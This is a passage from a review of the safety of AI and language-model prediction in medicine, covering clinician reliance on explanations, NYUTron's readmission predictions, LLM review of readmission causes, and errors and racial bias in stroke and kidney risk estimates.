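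*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Clinicians performed better with explanations in five of the 13, about the same in six and worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations lowered clinicians' trust or understanding when the advice was wrong, a result consistent with the safety argument. The counts give small and large studies equal weight. Most of the 45 studies involved images, and only three concerned triage or risk assessment.

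Explanations sometimes help. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which marks on X-rays made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate, but not radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also found a benefit, but it tested only correct advice, so the explanations may have helped only by making the advice more persuasive.

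The result that best fits the safety argument comes from people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), when people interpreting radiology reports started with a wrong answer and received a wrong prediction, their answers shifted towards the correct one if they also saw the explanation for the prediction. The explanation may have made them reconsider the report. Clinicians may react differently, because one study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that they often skip explanations or use them to confirm what they already think.

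### Remedies

A common proposal is for doctors to write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This preserves an independent opinion, but it may also make doctors slower to accept good advice. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. However, overall performance tends to improve when doctors make more use of a model that is usually right, so this result doesn't show which order is better when the model is wrong.

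Explanations could also show reasons to doubt the estimate. Spitzer and colleagues' list of five diagnoses does something similar by offering four alternatives to the first, but radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis far more often with the list than with the other formats. The researchers suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others. Evidence against a specific estimate, such as a statement that the patient now takes every dose, might work better because it gives the doctor a fact to check.

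Systems can also display the certainty of their estimates. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In another, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. Hospitals should therefore check that certainty levels are well calibrated before displaying them, because clinicians could find a wrong estimate especially persuasive when it is shown with high certainty.

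Training alone seems to give doctors little protection against wrong advice. All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Jackson and colleagues found that education didn't change clinicians' trust, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or led to worse decisions. Showing clinicians how well a system had performed did raise their trust, but that helps only if the figures apply to their own patients.

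In one study in the same review, clinicians agreed with a system more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it described the situation neutrally. "Estimated risk of readmission: 34%" may therefore leave more room for judgement than "Arrange a nurse's visit", although it could also lead doctors to ignore good advice more often. Designers have also proposed adding friction, such as asking doctors to confirm a decision before it takes effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues report this as an untested suggestion from design sessions with eight clinicians.

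Making advice easier to check may be more promising. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. That is a reason to link each factor to its source in the record. It may also be why explanations help so little when checking them takes as much work as making the decision from scratch.

Doctors could also learn from their own results. None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on how well they had used a system, and only two took place in real care. Readmission prediction would be a good use for such feedback because the outcome is known within 30 days. A hospital could show doctors how often patients came back after they had followed or overruled the model. The hospital would need to account for the care those patients received, since a nurse's visit that prevents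 a readmission makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

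## Safety in predicting hospital readmission

Jiang and colleagues built NYUTron, a language model that predicts readmission, at NYU Langone Health in New York. It is one of the few language models that researchers have tested on patients as they left hospital. The published figures are detailed enough to work out what its warnings would mean on a ward.

### Training and baseline

Jiang and colleagues pretrained NYUTron on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, then fine-tuned it on up to 392,336 labelled discharge notes. As a baseline, they trained XGBoost on the four items in LACE. On discharges from later months than the training notes, NYUTron's AUC was 79.9% (0.799 on the scale used so far), about 5 points above the baseline.

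That advantage depended on the amount of labelled data. With 100 or 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron and the baseline did about equally well. A small hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may therefore gain little over the baseline, which uses four items the hospital already has.

Six doctors also predicted readmission from 20 discharge notes. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 patients who returned, while the median doctor identified half. Both wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who did not return. This is weak evidence that NYUTron predicts readmission better than doctors, because the sample was tiny and five of the six doctors worked in neurosurgery.

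The AUC fell as the tests came closer to real use, from 84.1% on notes from the same years as the training data to 80.2% on notes from later months and 78.7% in the live test. A hospital given only the first figure would overestimate how well the model predicts readmission in practice.

### The live test

From January to April 2022, NYUTron estimated the risk of readmission within 30 days each time a doctor signed a discharge note. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 (11.2%) were followed by a readmission in that time. The researchers had chosen a 7% threshold to catch more than 80% of readmissions, and at that threshold NYUTron caught 2,692, a recall of 82.3%. Its precision was 20.6%.

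The paper doesn't state how many patients NYUTron flagged, but the number follows from the precision:

flags = 2,692 / 0.2058 ≈ 13,080

That is about 45% of all discharges. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | 10,388 | 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | 15,627 | 16,206 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

About 21% of the patients NYUTron flagged returned, compared with 3.6% of the others. But it also flagged 40% of the patients who did not return, far more than the one in nine it flagged in the comparison with doctors. A hospital with only enough nurses to visit one patient in ten would still have to choose among the flagged patients, and the obvious way is to start with the highest scores.

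### Predicted and preventable readmissions

A readmission can be easy to predict and impossible to prevent. After the live test, doctors reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They read the discharge note and the admission note from the patient's return, and judged 27 of the 100 preventable. For every 100 patients that NYUTron flags, this implies:

100 × 0.206 × 0.27 ≈ 5.6 preventable readmissions

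Of 100 flagged patients, about 79 would not return, 15 would return whatever the hospital did, and 5 or 6 would have a preventable readmission. The hospital would have to help about 18 flagged patients to reach one whose readmission was preventable. If a nurse's visit prevented a third of these readmissions, preventing one would take about 54 visits.

This calculation assumes that the 100 reviewed cases were typical of all 2,692, and they probably weren't. The main text of the paper calls them a random sample, but according to the methods section, the researchers took the 10 highest-scoring and 10 lowest-scoring cases from each of the five largest departments. This leaves out cases with middling scores and gives paediatrics as much weight as internal medicine. The true share of preventable cases could be higher or lower than 27%.

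The reviewers' judgement of what was avoidable is also uncertain. They knew that each patient had come back, which can make a problem look more avoidable than it seemed at discharge. In addition, 40 of the cases came from paediatrics or obstetrics and gynaecology, outside the reviewers' own fields of internal medicine and neurosurgery.

### Planned returns get the highest scores

Of the 100 readmissions, 39 were planned. NYUTron's average estimate of readmission risk was 82.1% for these and 31.9% for the unplanned ones, probably because discharge notes often mention a planned return, such as the next round of chemotherapy. The size of the gap is unreliable because the sample contained only the extremes, but the gap is large enough that NYUTron probably does tend to give planned readmissions higher estimates.

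A hospital that starts with the highest scores could therefore send its nurses mainly to patients who already have a date to come back. These invented patients show why the ranking by risk differs from the ranking by benefit:

| Patient | Risk with usual care | Risk with a nurse's visit | Readmissions prevented per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next chemotherapy already booked | 90% | 90% | 0 |
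| Very advanced heart failure | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Heart failure, often misses doses | 34% | 24% | 10 |

Planned returns can also inflate the AUC. The AUC for all readmissions is an average of the AUCs for planned and unplanned ones, weighted by their shares. Suppose that 39% of all readmissions were planned and that NYUTron ranked them with an AUC of 0.95 (an invented figure). The AUC for unplanned readmissions would then be:

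(0.787 − 0.39 × 0.95) / 0.61 ≈ 0.68

The published 78.7% doesn't measure how well NYUTron finds the patients a hospital could help, though the true figure may be better. Leaving planned readmissions out of both training and testing would address this problem directly.

### Departments and age groups

NYUTron's AUC also varied widely between departments. It was 90.1% in neurology but 68.0% in internal medicine, and 63.8% for internal medicine's cancer patients. Among patients over 40, the AUC fell with each decade of age and was lowest for those aged 80 to 90. That was the largest age group, so a shortage of examples can't explain the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the AUC fell because older patients have more illnesses and more complex ones. The estimate therefore deserves less confidence for older patients, such as the 78-year-old with heart failure.

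Performance also varied by month. July had the second-lowest AUC, and the researchers speculate that new doctors, who start that month, write notes differently. If so, a model that uses notes can get worse even when the patients and the software stay the same.

### Transfer between hospitals

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, looked more closely at such differences. They started with NYUTron's pretrained network and fine-tuned it on notes that doctors write at admission, which would give a hospital more time to act. They trained it on four hospitals in one health system together, then tested it on new patients from the following six months:

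| Hospital | Training notes | AUC, shared model | AUC, model fine-tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% |

At Hospital 4, the shared model ranked patients barely better than chance, although that hospital belonged to the same system and had supplied some of the training notes. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own notes improved the ranking, but it was still poor.

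An ordinary test would have missed this failure. On a random sample of Hospital 4's notes from the same period as the training data, the shared model had an AUC of 70.9%. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own patients, using records more recent than the training data.

The model also did worse for some groups across the whole system. Its AUC was 80.8% for young adults but 64.8% for patients over 60, and it was 58.1% for patients with the most severe combinations of chronic disease. It was 76.4% for patients with private insurance and 65.2% for those with government insurance. Age may explain part of this insurance gap, because government insurance includes Medicare, the US programme for people aged 65 and over.

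Calibration was also poor. The average gap between estimated and observed risk was 0.22, higher than the readmission rate at any of the four hospitals. Local fine-tuning reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3. Jiang and colleagues had described the original NYUTron as well calibrated, but they rescaled its estimates before checking calibration.

A model's AUC falls further when it is used in another health system. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, introduced Lang1, a family of larger models trained on NYU's notes and text from the internet. The version with a billion parameters, about nine times as many as NYUTron, reached about 77% for readmission at NYU after fine-tuning. On records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, the model fine-tuned at NYU scored 66.4%, and one fine-tuned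 on the Boston records scored 67.7%. Since local training helped so little, most of the gap between NYU and Boston must come from something else, such as the patients, the notes or how each hospital records readmissions.

Without fine-tuning, the same Lang1 model scored 48%, no better than guessing. Further pretraining improved its reading comprehension but not its predictions of readmission.

### The search for a benefit

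The live test could not show whether NYUTron helps patients, because it had no comparison group and the researchers designed it to measure predictions, not to change care. According to Fox's *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*, the system emailed its predictions to doctors, and the team planned a clinical trial of interventions based on them. No results from such a trial seem to have appeared, but NYU Langone Health says its hospitals use the tool.

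The closest evidence comes from a system that does not use a language model. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) extended a follow-up programme at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California to low-risk patients, using causal machine learning to estimate how much each patient would benefit. They randomly assigned 9,959 of these patients to usual care or to the programme, which included a check of their medicines, an appointment with their regular doctor and weekly phone calls for 30 days. In the programme group, 7.7% were readmitted, compared with 8.2% under usual care. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, the programme prevented one readmission for every 200 patients.

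Even a perfect prediction of readmission can only be as useful as the help that follows it. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Remote Monitoring Alone Fails to Reduce Readmissions for Sepsis, Trial Finds* reports on a trial of four kinds of remote monitoring, using tools such as smartphone questionnaires and connected blood pressure monitors. None reduced readmissions after sepsis or pneumonia more than usual follow-up did.

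### Why readmission is a difficult target

Better models have raised the AUC for readmission only slowly. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.68 for LACE, 0.75 to 0.76 for a neural network from an earlier study of 216,221 patients, and 0.68 on MIMIC-IV for a recent model that combines notes with tabular data.

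One reason is that much of what brings a patient back happens after the discharge note is written. Whether the 78-year-old returns depends not only on the heart failure but also on whether the pharmacy has the tablets, a clinic has a free appointment that week and anybody at home notices swollen ankles. Hospital policy also matters, because one emergency department may admit a breathless patient overnight whom another might treat and send home.

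Payment also influences readmissions, because US hospitals can lose money if too many patients return. In the NYUTron review, 61 of the 100 readmissions were unplanned, and 50 of those would have counted towards a penalty. The reviewers considered only 27 of the 50 preventable. A hospital could lower its count by improving care or by keeping returning patients in the emergency department without admitting them, and the label would be the same either way.

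The label also depends on rules that researchers choose. Jiang and colleagues counted any admission note in their own hospitals within 30 days. Zhu and colleagues, whose ClinicRealm tests included prediction from intensive care notes, defined the event in their prompt as an unplanned readmission or death. Here is how each definition treats four patients, if the researchers have only their own hospital's admission records and, for Zhu and colleagues, the date of death:

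| What happens within 30 days | Jiang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency return to the same hospital | Readmitted | Event |
| Planned chemotherapy at the same hospital | Readmitted | No event |
| Emergency admission to a hospital in another system | Not readmitted | No event |
| Death at home | Not readmitted | Event |

The NYUTron rule counts a patient who dies at home in the first week as not readmitted, the same as one who recovers. If the definition counts deaths as well as readmissions, a model can score well partly by recognising patients who are close to death, which language models do much better than predicting readmission. AUCs from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking the definitions.

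### How a low score can withhold help

Errors in the label can harm patients. Suppose that the 78-year-old lives far from the hospital and would go to a nearer one in an emergency:

1. In earlier years, patients from the same area also went to the nearer hospital when they got worse. The first hospital's records show no return, so the training data labels these patients "not readmitted".
2. The model learns to associate details in their notes, such as the name of a town, with a low risk.
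3. It gives the 78-year-old an estimate of 5%, which is below the 7% threshold.
4. The hospital now sends nurses only to flagged patients, so this patient loses a visit that everyone with heart failure used to get.
5. Nobody discovers the missed doses. The patient gets worse and goes to the nearer hospital, or dies at home.
6. The first hospital again records no readmission. The estimate of 5% looks correct, and the case becomes training data for the next version.

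A hospital can't find this error by auditing against its own records, because they contain the same gap as the training data. It would need admission records from other hospitals, as well as death records.

The harm to patients who aren't flagged depends on the fourth step, the nurse's visit. If the visit is an extra service for flagged patients, unflagged patients lose nothing they already had. If it replaces a service for everyone, the 579 returning patients whom NYUTron didn't flag would lose that service. Jiang and colleagues suggest follow-up calls even for low-risk patients and more care to avoid discharging high-risk patients early, with doctors supervising the choice.

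The care patients receive can also make their risk scores misleadingly low, as intensive care did for patients with asthma in the pneumonia project. If a nurse visits everyone with heart failure, few of them may return to the hospital, but only while the visits continue.

### How a label in a note can reach the score

A high score can also do harm. Suppose the 78-year-old misses two weeks of tablets because the pharmacy has stopped delivering. A doctor writes "non-compliant with medication" without recording the reason, and colleagues copy the phrase into later notes. By the next admission, the patient's daughter is collecting the tablets and filling a pill box.

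The model has learned that patients whose notes mention non-compliance return more often, so it estimates the risk of readmission at 34% instead of 20%. The explanation accurately lists non-compliance as a factor, but the discharge team may take this as a second opinion about the patient's character, although it comes only from the first doctor's remark. They might decide that a home visit would be wasted on someone who ignores advice, or lecture a patient whose real problem was the delivery. The next note then mentions both non-compliance and a high risk of readmission, and it also goes into the model.

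The higher score could also help the patient if it leads to a visit from a nurse who asks why the doses were missed. Whether it helps or harms depends partly on the wording the team reads. The note "Missed two weeks of tablets in March, pharmacy stopped delivering" identifies a problem the hospital can fix, and its date shows that the problem may be over. Nobody seems to have measured how often an outdated label changes both a readmission score and the care that follows.

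### Listing reasons for past readmissions

A language model can also look for what led to a readmission after it has happened. Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, did this at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, which mainly treats patients with few other options. Claude Opus 4.5 read notes from the first stay, the clinic visits afterwards and the readmission. It listed things the hospital might have done differently, gave each a confidence score, and extracted evidence for and against each from the record.

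The contrary evidence helps guard against outdated labels. If the model suggested missed doses as a reason for the 78-year-old's return, a reviewer could see the remark about non-compliance next to the later one about the pill box.

The team ran the system on 500 readmissions of patients with heart failure, chronic lung disease, heart attacks or pneumonia, and 484 had at least one factor above the confidence cut-off. These are some of the themes:

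| Theme | Share of the 484 readmissions |
|---|---|
| Gaps in coordinating care | 94% |
| No early follow-up after discharge | 93% |
| Condition not resolved at discharge | 78% |
| Trouble getting or taking medicines | 58% |
| Substance use that made the illness worse | 20% |

Most of these themes combine illness with access to care, which is consistent with readmission being hard to predict from a patient's condition alone. The medicines theme groups patients who couldn't get their tablets with those who didn't take them, so the hospital would have to review the individual cases before deciding what to do.

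The percentages also don't show what caused the readmissions, because every patient in the study had been readmitted. If 93% of patients who weren't readmitted also had no early follow-up, its absence wouldn't explain the readmissions. Vossler and colleagues present the factors as ideas for the hospital to test and don't use them in the care of individual patients.

Clinicians checked far fewer cases than the system processed. Before the large run, they rated 210 factors from 44 other readmissions on a five-point scale, giving 290 ratings in all. The model's rating was within one point of the clinician's in 71.0% of them. This standard is lenient, since two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time (13 of the 25 pairs). But even clinicians were within one point of each other only 72.5% of the time on 20 factors that five of them rated.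 The model was within one point of them 65.0% of the time on those factors, and the difference could be due to chance.

The clinicians also judged each factor from the reasoning and evidence the model had extracted, because reading whole charts would have taken too long. They could reject weak factors but had little chance of noticing any the model had missed. The team invited comments on missing factors and received none, which it attributes to a lack of time. The team ran the model only once per case, with some randomness, so a second run might have listed different factors for the same patient.

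The system's main advantage is speed. The hospital's earlier manual review took about 100 hours of staff time for 25 patients, whereas the model reviewed all 500 readmissions in about half an hour. Staff could use some of the time saved to read a random sample of full charts, including those of patients who were not readmitted.

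## Safety in predicting stroke

Clinicians often use stroke estimates to decide who should take a drug that can itself cause harm, whereas they use readmission estimates mostly to decide who gets extra attention after leaving hospital. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, can take anticoagulants (blood thinners). These prevent many strokes but make serious bleeding more likely, including bleeding into the brain. For other people, the decision is usually whether to start drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol. These tend to have milder side effects, but people may take them for decades.

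Errors in either direction can therefore hurt patients. Suppose an anticoagulant prevents two-thirds of strokes and causes 10 extra serious bleeds a year per 1,000 patients. If a stroke and a serious bleed are equally bad, the drug does more good than harm only when the yearly risk of stroke is above 1.5%. Here is what happens when a model's estimate falls on the wrong side of that line:

| True yearly risk | Model's estimate | Decision | Result per 1,000 patients |
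|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Treat | 7 strokes prevented, 10 extra bleeds |
| 2% | 1% | Don't treat | 13 preventable strokes, 10 bleeds avoided |

A model that doubles everyone's risk makes the first mistake, even if it ranks patients perfectly.

These mistakes are also slow to show up. A hospital can check a 30-day readmission prediction after 30 days, but it has to wait ten years to check a ten-year stroke estimate, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. Treatment also makes the estimate harder to check, because an anticoagulant may prevent the stroke that the model predicted.

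### One misread line in a note

One of the items in CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the points score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, is a past stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage whose symptoms soon pass. Suppose a 62-year-old man has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, and his note includes "no history of TIA". A language model misses the "no":

| Item | Points | Correct | Misread |
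|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 65–74, or 75 and over | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Past stroke, TIA or similar clot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Disease of the arteries | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a score of 2 or more as a clear reason to prescribe an anticoagulant. Because of the misreading, this man would therefore receive a drug, and face a risk of bleeding, for a TIA he never had. If he had had a TIA and the model missed it, his score would fall from 3 to 1 and he might go without a drug he needs.

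The same misreading might make no difference to another patient. If the 78-year-old with heart failure also had atrial fibrillation, the score would be at least 3 without a TIA and at least 5 with one, and the advice would be the same either way. A model's average accuracy in reading notes doesn't show how many of its mistakes would change treatment.

As with the misread note about missed doses, an explanation that listed "past TIA: 2 points" would match the calculation but be wrong about the patient. It would also look normal, because a past TIA is a well-known warning sign of stroke.

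The system that Imrie and colleagues connected to this score could also look up information in the paper that introduced the score and in British guidelines on atrial fibrillation. Even so, one of its two wrong answers left out the exact cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, which a doctor needs to turn a score into a decision. The test questions were about using the score, so they don't show how well the system would find a statement in a long discharge letter that the patient has not had a TIA.

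### Scores from real discharge letters

Roeschl and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the discharge letters of 179 patients treated for atrial fibrillation at a German heart centre. They removed any scores that doctors had written in the letters, then had the models calculate each patient's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. Two cardiologists independently worked out the correct scores, and a third settled their disagreements.

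Every model added up its listed items correctly in more than 97% of cases, so nearly all the errors came from the items themselves. On average, the models got 91.7% of items right. If mistakes were independent, they would get all seven right for only about 55% of patients (0.917⁷).

The researchers then asked the models about each item separately, with detailed instructions written by experts, and used code to add up the scores. Accuracy rose to 97.4% per item, or about 83% for getting all seven right, on the same assumption. Letting the models look up definitions in the medical literature instead didn't consistently help.

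Some mistakes came from the term "high blood pressure", which has different meanings in different scores. Doctors use a second score, HAS-BLED, to judge the risk of bleeding on an anticoagulant. It gives a point for high blood pressure only if the upper reading is above 160, but the models often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. A doctor who saw the inflated bleeding score might hesitate to prescribe an anticoagulant that the patient needs.

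The doctors' own scores were also imperfect and tended to be too low, perhaps because busy doctors copied old ones. Among 142 patients with a doctor's score on record, the system using DeepSeek-R1 correctly raised 11 patients' scores to the treatment threshold and lowered two below it. Both the system and the doctors missed two others who should have reached the threshold. The new scores were not used in treatment, and the researchers had corrected scanning errors in the letters by hand, so the system might do less well in routine use. Still, this system, which uses the model only for reading, provides the best evidence so far that a language model could make stroke scores safer.

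Models are less reliable with more complicated formulas. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, 11 models read 30 invented cases and assigned each patient to a European cardiovascular risk category. They extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, but their final categories agreed only moderately with those of three cardiologists. Ten of the 11 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could leave people without drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol.

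Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, consider language models unreliable for calculating risk because the models generate likely text instead of applying a fixed equation. But they also cite surveys in which fewer than half of doctors regularly used a risk calculator, and doctors relying on their own judgement underestimated the risk of nearly two-thirds of high-risk patients. A hospital should therefore compare a model with its doctors' current practice as well as with the correct score.

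### Fitting a formula to a model's answers

If a language model estimates stroke risk directly, there are no points to check. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, found a way to measure how much weight such a model gives each factor on average. They generated 20,000 simulated patients, described each by 19 factors such as age, smoking and atrial fibrillation, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the risk of a stroke within ten years. They asked ten times per patient, which gave 200,000 answers from each model. Then they fitted a linear formula to the answers:

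estimated risk (%) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × diabetes + b₃ × atrial fibrillation + …

This formula is a surrogate, like LIME's weighted sum, but it covers all patients instead of one. These are some of the weights, in percentage points of ten-year risk:

| Factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4.0 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
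| Diabetes | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Heart failure | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Current smoking | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

All three models raised the risk for each of these factors, as a doctor would expect, so a list of factors without numbers would look much the same for each model. But atrial fibrillation counted about two and a half times as much in Claude's answers as in GPT-4's. For a 45-year-old woman in one of the printed prompts, who smokes and has kidney disease and very high blood pressure, the formulas give about 9% for GPT-4 and Gemini and 14.5% for Claude. Asking again can change the estimate as much as switching models. The three sample answers printed for her are 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2%.

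Han and colleagues then applied the formulas to 370,149 people in the UK Biobank, of whom 2.3% had a stroke within ten years. The C-index was 0.711 for GPT-4's formula, 0.713 for Claude's, 0.712 for Gemini's and 0.712 for the revised Framingham Stroke Risk Profile, an established score. The weights from the language models' answers therefore ranked people by risk about as well as those that researchers derived by following real patients.

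The models' formulas were less well calibrated. GPT-4's formula gave an average estimate of 5.1%, more than double the observed risk. Claude's gave 3.1%, and the Framingham score gave 2.5%.

A parallel experiment on heart attacks and strokes together shows how overestimating risk could affect treatment. US guidelines recommend a cholesterol-lowering statin from a ten-year risk of about 7.5%. The standard US equations put 40% of the UK Biobank participants at or above that threshold, though only 6.4% had a heart attack or stroke. GPT-4's formula ranked people by risk slightly better than those equations did, but its median estimate was 13.0%, so it would put more than half of the participants above the threshold.

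These results describe the formulas. The language models never estimated the risk of anyone in the UK Biobank. The stroke formulas account for 80% to 88% of the variation in the models' answers. The rest includes random differences between repeated answers and any effects that depend on combinations of factors. An average weight hides such effects, as a Shapley value can.

A straight-line formula can also give healthy people a negative risk, which is impossible. For a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has no illnesses and has normal test results, GPT-4's formula gives a stroke risk of roughly −6%. One likely reason is that each disease was present in half the simulated patients, so few of them were as healthy as she is.

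Han and colleagues suggest using SHAP on the formula to explain estimates for individual patients. The explanation would be faithful to the formula, but not necessarily to what the language model did with that patient's record. The experiment used no doctors' notes. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the weights may be quite different for current models. The method should work on any model that answers enough questions, and a hospital could repeat it whenever its supplier changes the model.

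### Race in the kidney estimates

The method is probably most useful for finding a weight that shouldn't be there. Doctors use age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Scientists have since rejected that adjustment, and the 2021 version leaves race out.

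Han and colleagues asked the same three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients, each described by age, sex, creatinine and race, and fitted an equation of the same form to the estimates. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients, Claude's were 22.7% higher, and Gemini's were less than 1% higher. GPT-4 had apparently learned the old equation almost exactly, and Claude's adjustment for race was even larger.

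A higher number means healthier kidneys, so this error can hide disease. Suppose GPT-4 and Claude each give a White patient a result of 54, below the threshold of 60 that doctors commonly use for chronic kidney disease. A Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result would get about 62 from GPT-4 and 66 from Claude, both above the threshold. Missing the disease could then make the patient's stroke estimate too low, because chronic kidney disease adds about 5.5 points in both models' stroke formulas.

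Race wasn't one of the 19 factors in the stroke experiment, so the results don't show whether the models also adjust stroke risk directly for race. Han and colleagues call their method a "red-flag indicator" and warn that finding no flag doesn't prove there is no bias. The method can only measure the factors that researchers think to vary.

### Predicting strokes from family doctors' notes

*MedGate-Fusion* (Khdr, Noaeen and colleagues, 2026) used the earliest available records of 102,736 patients in Canadian primary care, including real notes, to predict who would have a first stroke diagnosis within five years. A small language model converted the notes to numbers, and a second model used ten routine markers such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.74 with the markers alone, 0.842 with the notes alone, and 0.848 with both.

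Notes seem to improve stroke prediction a great deal, but part of the advantage may be leakage. Before training, Khdr and colleagues replaced words such as "stroke" and "infarct" with a neutral marker. The marker still shows that one of those words appeared, and a model can learn what it usually stands for. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret the result for notes cautiously. They also don't describe removing patients who had already had a stroke, so the model may partly have recognised old strokes instead of predicting new ones.

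The patients who went on to have a stroke had less LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, than those who didn't (2.4 against 2.8 mmol/L). Perhaps more of them were already taking statins because their doctors knew they were at risk. An explanation that listed low LDL as raising the risk could be faithful to the model, but a doctor who stopped a statin because of it would repeat the asthma mistake.

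The combined model's estimates look unsafe to use as percentages. Khdr and colleagues describe them as reliable and report a Brier score of 0.065. This score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a stroke, 0 for none), so lower is better. But 5.4% of the patients had a stroke, and giving every patient an estimate of 5.4% would score about 0.052.

The training method may explain the high estimates. Because strokes were rare, the researchers gave each patient who had one about 17 times the weight of a patient who didn't. This helps a model learn from rare events, but it also raises the estimates. In the extreme case, a patient with a true risk of 5.4% gets an estimate of 50%. The ranking can still be useful. The tenth of patients with the highest estimates included about half of all the strokes, so roughly 27% of that group had one. A clinic could use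 the ranking to decide whom to invite for a check-up, but it would have to recalibrate the estimates before basing a prescription on them.

### Caution and accuracy after a bleeding stroke

Doctors also need predictions after a stroke has happened. *COPE* (2025) introduced a system that reads clinical notes and predicts how disabled a patient will be 90 days later. It predicted the exact grade of disability for 32.8% of patients and came within one grade for 74.4%. An estimate that is too pessimistic could be especially harmful here, because a team that expects a poor recovery may treat the patient less actively and make that outcome more likely.

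Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested whether GPT-5.5 Thinking could predict delayed cerebral ischaemia. When a weak spot in an artery bursts and bleeds around the brain, some patients develop this complication several days later, losing blood supply to part of the brain. It is hard to spot in sedated patients. The researchers gave the model data on patients at a Turkish hospital from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and finally from days 1, 3 and 5. Two experienced intensive care specialists judged the same data. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 developed the complication.

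| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.703–0.747 | 0.712–0.764 |
| Rated low-risk, all assessments | 21.8% | about 40% |
| Rated low-risk, complication developed | 3.3–11.7% | 11.7–23.3% |
| Rated low-risk, no complication | 30.5% | about 53% |

The model did better than the specialists on false reassurance, shown in the third row. By day 5, it had wrongly rated only two of the 60 patients as low-risk. But it ranked patients no better than the specialists did. It gave less false reassurance because it rated fewer patients as low-risk overall, including those who were fine. A rule that rated everyone high-risk would give no false reassurance, but it would be useless for telling patients apart.

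Flagging more patients, as the model does, may still be worthwhile for a complication that is dangerous and treatable, if the hospital can afford the extra scans and monitoring. The specialists could have achieved something similar by lowering their own threshold. A hospital that compares a model with its doctors should therefore check how many patients each wrongly flags as well as how many each misses.

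The model's AUC rose from 0.703 on day 1 to 0.747 on day 5 as more data came in. However, 16 patients had already developed the complication by day 5, so the later data may have contained signs of it. Without those patients, the AUC was 0.706 on day 1 and 0.710 on day 5. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan had an AUC of 0.716 in the main group, and the model was not clearly better at any stage.

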